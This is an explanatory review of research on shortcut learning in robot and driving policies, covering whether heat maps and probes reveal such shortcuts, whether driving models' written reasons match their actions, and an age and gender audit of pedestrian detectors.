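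Overlap between the sub-datasets attacks the link directly. Xing and colleagues add up how much of each sub-dataset consists of values that also occur in the other. This sum, K, runs from 0 when nothing is shared to 4 when everything is, and they derive an upper limit from it:

normalised mutual information ≤ (4 − K) ÷ (C + 4 − K)

When the two sub-datasets overlap completely, the limit is zero, which would rule out any correlation. However, the proof relies on an unstated assumption that shared values are equally common in both. Suppose both contain viewpoints A and B and instructions C and D, but A and C each make up 90 per cent of the first, while B and D each make up 90 per cent of the second. The overlap is complete (K is 4), yet in the combined data 82 per cent of recordings from viewpoint A show instruction C, and the normalised mutual information is 0.32. A maker therefore cannot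 rule out a shortcut by listing the conditions its data cover. An inspector would also need to know how often each condition occurs with each task.

These formulas measure the opportunity for a shortcut but do not explain why a policy takes it when the instruction is an equally good guide. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), attributes such choices to ordinary training, which minimises average error and tends to favour whichever predictive feature is easier to learn. Xing and colleagues show that, in a simple linear model, a factor gains influence faster early in training if its values lie further apart. In the robot data they examined, images differed more between sub-datasets than instructions did, which may be why policies rely on the image. They proved the effect only for the linear model, so it remains a plausible hypothesis for large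 networks.

### Simulated arms and ten camera angles

Xing and colleagues tested the theory in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. They used one of its task sets, in which the arm puts a bowl on a plate. The ten tasks differ in where the bowl starts, and the instruction names the place. The researchers divided tasks into two groups, filmed each group from its own range of angles, and then tested the policies with the ranges swapped.

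Their predictions mostly held for the three policies they trained. Widening the range of angles within each group, or moving the two ranges closer together, made the policies rely less on the shortcut and raised success from zero. Adding more starting positions also helped the two policies that received instructions, π0 and the smaller MiniVLA, but not the third, which worked from images alone. The shortcut faded before the arms began to succeed, so a policy can stop doing the wrong task well before it can do the right one. The researchers chose camera angles near the point where behaviour changed, so their results show which way each change in the data pushes a policy, but not how common shortcuts are in practice.

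When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, MiniVLA's success on new combinations fell to zero. If five tasks share each of two viewpoints, knowing the viewpoint still leaves five possible tasks, and the normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task is 0.46. With ten viewpoints, one per task, the viewpoint identifies the task exactly and the figure rises to 1. Someone who only counted camera angles would still have judged the ten-viewpoint dataset to be more diverse.

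Varying the camera viewpoint does not prevent an arm from learning a shortcut based on something else, such as an object's position. In *The Moving Eye*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a real arm to put pens in a holder, filming from many positions but keeping the holder in one place within each group of recordings. The arm succeeded in 95 per cent of trials when the holder was where it had been in training, and in 71.9 per cent when they moved the holder by its own diameter. An arm trained with both still and moving cameras, and with the holder in varied places, succeeded in 90.6 per cent after the same shift. Tang and colleagues infer that the first arm had partly memorised the holder's position. This is likely, but they measured only success, which can also fall because an arm performs worse in unfamiliar scenes. A separate score for doing the wrong task is useful for this reason.

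### Causal confusion, an earlier form of the fault

Researchers studied this kind of mistake in driving before vision-language-action models existed. A hypothetical network that brakes whenever the dashboard light is on has learned to treat an effect of braking as its cause. De Haan and colleagues call this shortcut causal confusion.

De Haan and colleagues use interventions to look for the true causes of the expert's actions. If a robot observes *n* factors, any subset of them could be the true causes, which gives 2 to the power of *n* possibilities. They train one network that can act on any of these subsets. To look for the right subset, they can ask an expert what to do in the situations where the subsets lead to the most different actions, or they can run the network with different subsets and see which does best. In the brake light example, switching the light on by hand and asking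 the driver whether to brake would be enough. Running the network with different subsets is unsuitable for a public road because the wrong ones would cause crashes, so a car maker would need a simulator or a closed course.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) places Xing and colleagues' result in the same family of problems as the "inertia problem", in which a driving policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. According to the paper, each problem has so far needed either its own fix or the general but demanding approach of continuing to ask the expert for corrections while the robot acts. Nobody has shown that a specific fix for one problem works on another.

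### Repairs to the training data

To repair the arm with the two bags, Xing and colleagues recorded demonstrations with a third object from both cameras and added them to the training data. In a separate attempt, they recorded nothing new and used an image-generating model to synthesize the other camera's view for every image. The table gives results on the swapped combinations.

| Training data | Shortcut degree | Success rate |
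|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object seen from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With synthetic viewpoints | 0.15 | 0.55 |

If each success rate covers both swapped combinations, with ten trials each, the arm succeeded in 4 of 20 trials before any repair, 15 with one repair and 11 with the other. The improvement from 4 to 15 is too large to explain by chance, but the difference between the two repairs could easily be chance.

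Adding the third object worked even though the dataset still lacked the missing combinations. No recording showed the snack bag being moved from viewpoint A, and viewpoint still perfectly distinguished the two original tasks. But viewpoint alone no longer determined what to do, because the correct object from either camera was sometimes the third one. If that object filled half of each sub-dataset, the normalised mutual information would fall from 1 to 0.4. A few well-chosen recordings can therefore help more than many more of the original kind.

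Xing and colleagues also tried swapping objects between images. They trained an arm to move a banana, always filmed from the left with a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon, always filmed from the right with no tablecloth. Pasting each fruit into the other's scenes reduced the shortcut degree from 0.8 to about 0.25.

Other researchers remove data instead of adding it. *CUPID* (2025) describes an arm that takes a book from a shelf, sometimes with another book lying on top. People had demonstrated two ways of taking the book, and each was more common with a particular background colour. When the background was white, the arm often pulled the book straight out and the book on top fell. The *CUPID* method estimates which demonstrations lead to failures, and removing those raised the success rate from 44 to 84 per cent.

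People can also make the recordings more varied by disrupting the task during recording. In *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies*, Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues (2026) had one person operate the robot while another kept interfering, for instance by taking an item back out of the box. In simulated packing tasks, this raised the success rate from 54.7 per cent with standard demonstrations to 69.7 per cent. Like Pomerleau with his shifted camera images, Kshitiz and colleagues set out to teach recovery. They did not measure shortcuts, so their result only indirectly supports using this approach to fix them.

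### Shortcuts in the models of 2026

Newer models have the same fault. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them in LIBERO without any instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1 per cent of tasks (97.1 per cent with instructions), and π0.5, the successor to π0, completed 51.7 per cent (96.9 per cent with instructions). The original π0 completed only 18.5 per cent. When asked to do different but feasible tasks in the same scenes, OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4 per cent of trials and the old training task in 78.6 per cent; for π0.5 the figures were 13.2 and 60.9 per cent. The greater difficulty of some new tasks cannot explain why the arms so often completed the old one instead.

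Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trace this to how people collect robot data. An operator usually repeats one task in one scene, so the image alone gives the instruction away. They express the consequence as an inequality:

I(instruction, action | image) ≤ H(instruction | image)

Given the image, the left side measures how much the instruction helps predict the action, and the right side measures how uncertain the instruction still is. If every scene has only one task, the right side is zero, so the instruction doesn't help the policy predict the action any better than the image alone.

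Results from LIBERO support the explanation. In one part, where several tasks share the same scene, a policy that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions succeeded in only 9.8 per cent of tasks, against 97.4 per cent for one trained with them. In the other three parts, the policy without instructions scored between 86.0 and 99.6 per cent, so a high score on those parts is no evidence that a robot follows instructions.

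The training data are only part of the cause. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) repeated Xing and colleagues' viewpoint test with more models and replaced the human scorers with a rule that counts a trial as a shortcut if the gripper first closes nearer to the wrong bowl position. The study also tested a repair called task scrubbing, which repeatedly alters the model's internal representation of the image during training so that the representation no longer reliably indicates the task. The table shows results on swapped combinations, averaged over three training runs.

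| Model | Shortcut rate | Success | Shortcut rate after scrubbing | Success after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% | 0% | 73% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 0% | 28% | 28% |

All four models learned from the same data, but SmolVLA, which is much smaller than π0, never took the shortcut of following the camera angle. It still failed nine times in ten, so avoiding the shortcut did not mean it could do the task. Results for π0.5 varied more than its average suggests. Scrubbing worked in two training runs, but in the third the arm still took the shortcut about 90 per cent of the time. A maker that repaired one copy of a model and tested another could therefore be badly misled.

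*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar improvement from training a policy to predict how the task would develop, using a representation that leaves out viewpoint and background. On swapped views, the shortcut degree fell from 0.73 to 0.05 and the success rate rose from zero to 58 per cent.

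Gerigk and colleagues also tested a real arm that had to put a cup on a target to the left or right. In training, purple cups always went left and green cups right. When the colours were swapped, one version of SmolVLA followed the colour instead of the instruction in 17.5 per cent of trials. When a blue towel had also been in the background of every purple-cup recording, the same model followed the visual cues in all swapped trials. Scrubbing eliminated the shortcut in both cases. The tests used a single training run per condition and only two tasks, and scrubbing requires a task label for every recording.

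A policy can respond to the instruction and still be using a shortcut. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in LIBERO scenes where the requested object had been moved and another put in its place. Five of the six reached almost exclusively for the old place, and π0.5 found the moved object in only 42 of 200 trials. The researchers then left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object. SmolVLA and two others reached for the place used in the scene's original task. The three π models mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training, so they had used the instruction to recall a place instead of finding the object. SmolVLA had passed the viewpoint test but failed this one, so passing a test for one shortcut does not rule out others.

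In π0.5, the part of the model that connects an object's name to the image followed the moved object even when the arm did not, so explaining a model by which parts of the image it attends to can mislead. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct route from instruction to movement, leaving only the route through the image, correct reaches rose from 29 to 64 out of 200 on a stricter count. A refined version of this intervention, which needs no retraining, raised task success from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent on a set of tasks with moved objects, though the arm still failed more often than it succeeded.

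Single words can trigger movements too. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a policy whose training data had linked "red" with moving down. The word still triggered a downward movement when researchers put the red object at the top.

Most of these experiments involve bowls, cups and bags, where a mistake harms nobody. An exception is *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), which tested a robot that helps a surgeon by following the suture. Outside the training environment, the success rates of two of the four policies fell from 50 and 65 per cent to 10 per cent each. For one of these two, most failures were depth errors, which suggests that it had used the background to judge distance. The study did not deliberately create that correlation or isolate its effect, so a shortcut is only the most likely explanation.

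### Policies trained on very large datasets

Companies train general-purpose robots on far more than 40 recordings, and it is harder to say what those robots have learned. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, contains over a million recordings. Xing and colleagues found that its parts hardly overlap, with only 165 of 182,158 distinct tasks occurring in more than one part. In a simulated scene, they told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can. Both tasks were in the training data, but in different parts.

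Lian and colleagues looked for the same weakness in two large parts of the collection. A policy trained on these parts without instructions had a training error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 with instructions, and failed almost completely in a simulator. They consider the two errors comparable and conclude that a policy can infer the task from the scene even when the training data are varied. But 0.13 is over 60 per cent higher than 0.08, so the instructions carried information that the images did not.

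Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified which features trigger the wrong task in policies trained on such collections. The repairs that worked on their own arm required knowing that the camera angle was the cause, and they knew this because they had introduced the problem deliberately. An engineer working with a million recordings from many laboratories would first have to find the feature, and Xing and colleagues leave automatic tools for this to future research.

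## Tests of whether explanations reveal a wrong correlation

Explanation methods are one way to look for the feature that a trained model uses as a shortcut. To test these methods, researchers plant a wrong correlation in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the explanation reveals it. Many of these tests use X-rays or photographs of animals, but engineers can apply the same methods to images from a robot's cameras.

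### Heat maps, local approximations and concepts

A heat map scores each pixel by its influence on the model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes another kind, layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network and gives each unit a share of the output in proportion to its contribution. If the output is 0.9 and two units contributed to it in the ratio 2 to 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.3. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

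The method works well in an example from Delzer and Bender. They trained a network to recognise smiles in watermarked portraits, where the watermark was usually bolder on the smiling faces. The heat maps highlighted the watermark.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), needs no access to the inside of the model. It divides an image into patches, hides random sets of them and records the model's output each time. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the altered images closest to the original:

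output ≈ *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

Here *z*₁ is 1 if the first patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and likewise for the other patches. The explanation consists of the patches with the largest weights *w*. The formula is only meant to hold for images close to the one being explained.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier they had trained badly on purpose, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

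An explanation can therefore help people find a fault, but this one was easy to find. Snow covers a large part of a picture and is easy to name, and nearly half the students had thought of it without help.

Concept-based methods ask about something a person can name, such as stripes. An engineer collects images with and without stripes and fits a flat boundary between the network's internal activations for the two sets. The direction perpendicular to that boundary, *v*, represents the concept, and the method measures how the output responds to a small step in that direction:

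sensitivity = gradient of the output with respect to the activations · *v*

A positive result means more of the concept raises the output. The engineer has to think of the concept before testing it. Other methods rank the training images by their influence on a particular prediction.

### Heat maps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on the model at all. In one check, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so it could only memorise the labels. If a heat map explains what a network has learned, it should change greatly in both cases.

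When the researchers destroyed much of what the network had learned, maps based on plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which measures influence at a late layer of the network. Maps from guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back to the image, stayed almost the same. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using the network. An engineer could see the neat outline of a pedestrian on such a map and wrongly conclude that the network had learned to recognise people.

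### Faults that the inspector has not been told about

A map that passes these checks depends on the model, but may still not help anyone find the model's faults. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They linked one class in each set to a planted signal: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

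To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they took images that lacked it and that the model had put in some other class, then added it:

spurious score = number that switch to the linked class ÷ number of images altered

They called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85, and sound if the score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. They compared each heat map with an ideal map that marked only the signal. Identical maps score 1, and two random images score close to 0. The table gives the results for hand X-rays with the tag.

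| Heat-map method | Faulty model | Sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

All four methods marked the tag when the model used it, but they also marked it, less strongly, when the model ignored it. With the dog photographs, the gradient map resembled the tag even more closely for the model that ignored it (0.76) than for the model that used it (0.71). A bright patch on a heat map is therefore weak evidence of a fault. Guided backpropagation marked the tag best but also gave the strongest false alarms on the hand X-rays, as expected of a method that mostly traces edges.

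On X-rays without the tag, the maps of faulty and sound models differed. For three of the four methods, their similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which Adebayo and colleagues class as weak. But an engineer with only one model cannot make this comparison, and a map of an X-ray without the tag cannot highlight the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even on images that contained it.

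The camera angle that misled Xing and colleagues' robot arm is probably more like the blur than the tag, because a change of viewpoint alters the whole image and leaves no single patch for a heat map to mark.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some participants that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal. The table shows the median scores.

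| What participants saw besides predictions | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people who had no warning less confident in the faulty model, but the typical participant rejected it only when given both a warning and concept scores. The explanations therefore helped mostly people who already knew what to look for.

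The conclusion of *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective* is not settled, because researchers have no agreed way to score explanation methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that works for every type of explanation and concludes that some explanations may be effective at finding unknown spurious correlations.

### Correcting a shortcut when data are scarce

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) automatically groups similar heat maps, so people don't have to examine thousands of them by eye. Each group may correspond to a different way of reaching the answer. To demonstrate this on handwritten digits, Delzer and Bender coloured half of the zeros red and left the rest of the digits white. SpRAy separated the zeros that the network recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape.

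Delzer and Bender made their main experiments harder by making the spurious correlation extremely strong, supplying few images, and leaving the same correlation in the validation data, which engineers use to choose between versions of a model. A robot maker whose recordings contain very few examples of the dangerous case is in a similar position. The experiments compared five correction methods, three of which use explanations. Four of the five require labels showing which images contain the misleading feature, so Delzer and Bender ran each of those four twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy.

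The methods that use explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which creates images altered slightly to change the model's answer and adds them to the training data. It is also the one that does not need the labels. SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or one group was very small. The validation data contained so few counterexamples to the shortcut that the researchers could not reliably tell which corrected model was best.

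### A mathematical limit on attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that some popular methods cannot answer certain questions about a model, however carefully engineers apply them. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for a reference input, such as a black image, or an average over many references.
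- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the features.

Suppose a braking system with one input feature outputs 0.1 at the feature's reference value and 0.9 at its current value. Completeness requires the feature's score to be 0.8, whether the output is still rising at the current value or has just passed a peak and started to fall. Someone who sees only the score therefore cannot tell whether a small increase in the feature would make the car brake harder or more gently.

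The theorem extends this to many features. It assumes that the model belongs to a class flexible enough to bend sharply near the input, as neural networks are, and that the inspector has only the scores to go on. For questions about how the model behaves near that input, the inspector then has no guarantee of beating this limit:

chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present + chance of ruling it out when it is absent ≤ 1

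Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1. The result is about the worst case, so it does not imply that the scores mislead on most trained networks. It also does not cover plain gradients, which are not complete. As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest making the question precise, after which engineers can often answer it directly by changing the input and running the model again.

### Signals inside the model

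Engineers can also study the activations inside a network. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as uncovering the causal mechanisms behind a model's output, and finds relatively little such work on robots. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that the developers of well-known robot policies such as RT-1 published pictures of the model's attention but no analysis of its internal representations.

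Engineers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a particular fact from a model's activations. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) used one on Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA. They built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. Given one scene of each kind, the probe would rank them correctly 99.8 per cent of the time, so the model had information about the obstacle. Yet 58.1 per cent of the planned paths ran into it.

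The plans depended mainly on the car's own recent speed. In 273 scenes from real drives, the planned distance rose with speed (correlation 0.65) but had no detectable relation to the obstacle's distance (0.01). Most of those obstacles were cars parked at the kerb that did not require braking, so the simulated pairs are stronger evidence.

Cercola and colleagues then checked whether the model could brake. Without changing its weights, they gave the part that generates the path the exact position of the obstacle, with a penalty for driving too far. Collisions in the planned paths fell to 14.5 per cent, all of them in scenes where the obstacle was only 8 metres away. The model had the information and could produce a safe plan, but it did not use that information when planning. An inspector who relied on the probe alone would have been falsely reassured, as would one who saw that π0.5 attended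 to the right object in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features that nobody has named in advance. These rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that a person can interpret each one. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found some features that were more active in a particular kind of failure and others that were more active in successes, and reports that unlearning reduces the failure. According to *RoboIRS* (2026), another group used sparse autoencoders to separate reusable movements from memorised episodes, then changed selected features to confirm that those features affected the robot.

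That last step matters because a feature can accompany a failure without causing it. A good reconstruction of the activations is not enough either. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five robot models in which averaging activations across positions reconstructed them well but destroyed information the robot needed to act.

### Reasons that driving models write

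Some newer driving models write a reason before they plan a path, for example that the car should slow down for a pedestrian. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish useful reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. They prove that faithful reasoning must be consistent with the scene, with itself and with the action. Consistent reasoning can still be unfaithful, because a model can write a consistent explanation and compute its action without using it.

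Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models with and without various inputs. A model that received no camera images and wrote no reasoning scored 92.5 out of 100 in simulated driving, against 92.4 for one with both. Without the car's speed, past positions and navigation goal, the score fell to 79.2. When the researchers mirrored the record of the car's past sideways movement, the model still wrote the correct direction for the scene but planned a path in the opposite direction in every case they inspected. Like the networks de Haan and colleagues described, these models had learned to continue what the car was already doing.

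In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of four finished models and measured how far the planned path moved. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase to isolate the effect of changing the meaning. The largest effect was in Alpamayo-1.5, where reversing the decision moved the path 19 per cent as far as blanking the cameras did. Blanking the cameras has a modest effect itself. Cercola and colleagues found that, in unusual traffic scenes, removing the record of the car's own motion changed the planned forward movement about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did.

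Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited text described the path. When Alpamayo-1.5's text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. For AutoVLA, another driving model, the path ended on the described side in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset. The endpoint is a crude measure, because a car that moves slightly left on a road curving right can still end up further to the right.

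Good agreement between a model's text and its actions does not show that the text affects the actions. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that when approaching hazards, the ORION model acted in line with its own reasoning more consistently than the two Alpamayo models did. They then replaced ORION's reasoning on an empty road.

| Text given to ORION as its reasoning | Share of steps with a shorter planned distance | Average change over 3 seconds |
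|---|---|---|
| Its own reasoning from a moment when it braked | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

The text affected the car regardless of its meaning. An auditor who only compared ORION's text with its actions would have ranked the least faithful model first.

Nguyen and colleagues got the opposite result for Alpamayo-1.5. On an empty road, text about a stopped car shortened the planned distance by 0.39 metres over two seconds, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it slightly. Repeating the false warning at every step left the car 20 metres behind after six seconds. The simulator's images differed from the model's training data, so the model probably relied more on text than it normally would.

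This is compatible with the weaker effects in the other studies. In Cercola and colleagues' scenes, the road was not empty. When they turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of written reasons that called for a stop rose from 10 to 99 per cent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changed the image, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the text. Together, the results suggest that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning has some influence on its driving, but other inputs can easily outweigh that influence.

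Better reasoning may still make the car safer. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to detect when Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning was going wrong and steer it towards better text. The share of reasoning that an AI judge rated correct rose from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent. In the 300 simulated scenes where the original model's path had differed most from the human driver's, collisions fell from 46 to 32.

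In the other 588 scenes, however, collisions rose from 98 to 104. The researchers chose the 300 scenes because the original model did poorly on them, so some improvement on a second attempt was likely anyway. But chance does not obviously explain all of the improvement, since a rival method that picked the best of four pieces of reasoning left collisions in those 300 scenes at 46.

### Reasons that robot arms write

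Karnik and colleagues made the same kind of correction to DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms. The model's statements about whether it was holding an object became much more accurate, but its success rate hardly changed (78.9 per cent before, 78.3 after). When the uncorrected model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved that way in 9 per cent of cases, moved the opposite way in 15 per cent and did not detectably move in 76 per cent. Some of the cases without movement may be harmless, because the model might restate an intention after carrying it out. But the arm also did no worse without meaningful text, completing 86 of 100 tasks with its own reasoning, 90 with gibberish and 91 with none. Differences that small could be chance.

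The reasoning text matters more when nothing else indicates what the arm should do. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave the same model instructions that named the wrong objects. Supplying the correct reasoning raised its success rate from 11.5 to 59.3 per cent.

An accident investigator therefore cannot treat a model's written explanation as a record of why a robot acted. The reliability of such explanations has to be tested for each model, and probably for each kind of situation.

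### Interpretable models or tested ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by restricting high-stakes decisions to models that people can follow directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a post hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model could replace it, and that users cannot tell which explanations are wrong.

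Rudin also disputes the assumption that simpler models are less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful facts, such as a person's age and criminal record, a short list of rules often predicts as well as a complicated model. If many models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that one of them is simple.

Camera images are harder to handle because a rule about a single pixel is meaningless. The same pixel may show tarmac in one frame and a pedestrian's coat in the next. Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and adds up the similarities. For example, it might identify a bird because the head resembles one in a labelled photograph. A braking system built this way could show which training image of a leg led it to detect a person.

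People can follow the comparison and the addition, but similarity still depends on features the network has learned. Two regions may match because of their shape, their colour or the snow behind them. Such a network would probably reveal reliance on a hospital tag, since the tag would appear as one of the matching parts. It would be less helpful for revealing reliance on a blurred background or a camera angle.

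The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still do not fully understand how lithium works. Plausible theories about why a treatment works have often turned out to be wrong. London concludes that people should ask for good evidence that a system is accurate and use the system only for purposes it has been tested for.

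The experiments with explanations mostly support London's distrust of plausible accounts. His approach also suits cameras, because testers can count missed pedestrians without interpreting pixels. But test data can contain the same misleading correlation as the training data. A model that relies on a hospital tag will do well on new X-rays from the same hospital, and ALVINN would have passed any number of tests in the direction it was trained.

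Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a system completes *n* independent trials without failing, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. To support a rate of one in a billion, the figure the National Academies committee cites for critical subsystems, a maker would need about three billion trials without a failure.

Explanations can make testing more efficient by suggesting what to test. If LIME highlights snow, an engineer can paste snow behind a hundred huskies and count how many the model then labels as wolves. If most are, the count establishes the fault, regardless of whether LIME is reliable. If none are, the test rules out only snow. A thousand heat maps highlighting the animal would not show that the model is sound, because some methods trace the animal's outline whatever the network has learned, and some faults are not tied to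 any region of the image.

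## Fairness audits of pedestrian detectors

A fairness audit tests a pedestrian detector on images of many people and compares how often it misses people in different groups. The bias it measures is unequal error, such as a higher miss rate for children than for adults, not the social stereotypes that can influence a robot's choice between people. Auditors can run the audit without explaining the model or seeing inside it, but they need enough people in each group and reliable labels for group membership.

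### Eight detectors and 20,000 pedestrians

*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) audited eight detectors common in research. Four are general object detectors, which also recognise things such as cars and traffic lights, and four specialise in pedestrians. The test images came from four collections of street scenes: CityPersons and EuroCity-Day (daytime only), EuroCity-Night (night), and BDD100k (both).

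None of the collections came with labels for age or gender. Two annotators independently marked each pedestrian as male or female and as a child or an adult, and a third person helped settle disagreements. They labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them. The annotators' agreement ranged from 0.80 to 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They could still have made the same mistakes, for example by taking a short adult for a child. The audit used 20,115 age labels, 16,070 gender labels and 3,513 skin-tone labels that already existed for BDD100k.

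A detector draws a box around each person it finds. Li and colleagues compared this box with one that a human annotator had drawn, and counted the person as detected if the overlap was more than 50 per cent:

overlap = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one of them

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (points) | Child rate ÷ adult rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.64% | 42.47% | 29.83 | 3.4 |
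| RetinaNet | 14.36% | 44.33% | 29.97 | 3.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.24% | 26.06% | 20.82 | 5.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.12% | 26.57% | 21.44 | 5.2 |
| ALFNet | 36.62% | 53.47% | 16.85 | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.74% | 50.42% | 12.68 | 1.3 |
| MGAN | 33.58% | 46.53% | 12.95 | 1.4 |
| PRNet | 44.69% | 61.25% | 16.56 | 1.4 |
| Average | 23.75% | 43.89% | 20.14 | 1.8 |

Every detector missed children more often than adults in all four collections, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and collection.

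The detectors' average miss rates differed little by gender or skin tone. They missed 21.52 per cent of women and 20.32 per cent of men, and 30.15 per cent of light-skinned people and 29.71 per cent of dark-skinned people.

Averaging over day and night hides a difference in the gender gap, which was 0.09 points in daylight and 3.37 points at night. At night, all eight detectors missed women more often than men, and six of the eight differences were statistically significant. Women are shorter than men on average, but height alone cannot explain the larger gap at night because the height difference also exists in daylight. Clothing might contribute, but the audit did not record it.

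Darkness affected the specialised detectors most. ALFNet's miss rate for adults rose from 26.52 per cent by day to 65.10 per cent at night, while Faster R-CNN's rose only from 4.50 to 7.34 per cent. Researchers often train the specialised detectors on CityPersons, so these models may have learned from few or no images of people in the dark.

### How a small gap can hide a poor detector

Fairness researchers call the gap in the table the equal opportunity difference. It compares the share of real cases that a system finds in each group. For a pedestrian detector, this is the same as comparing miss rates:

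(1 − adult miss rate) − (1 − child miss rate) = child miss rate − adult miss rate

Like the miss rate, the measure ignores false alarms. Auditors cannot group these by age anyway, because a false alarm is a box with no person in it.

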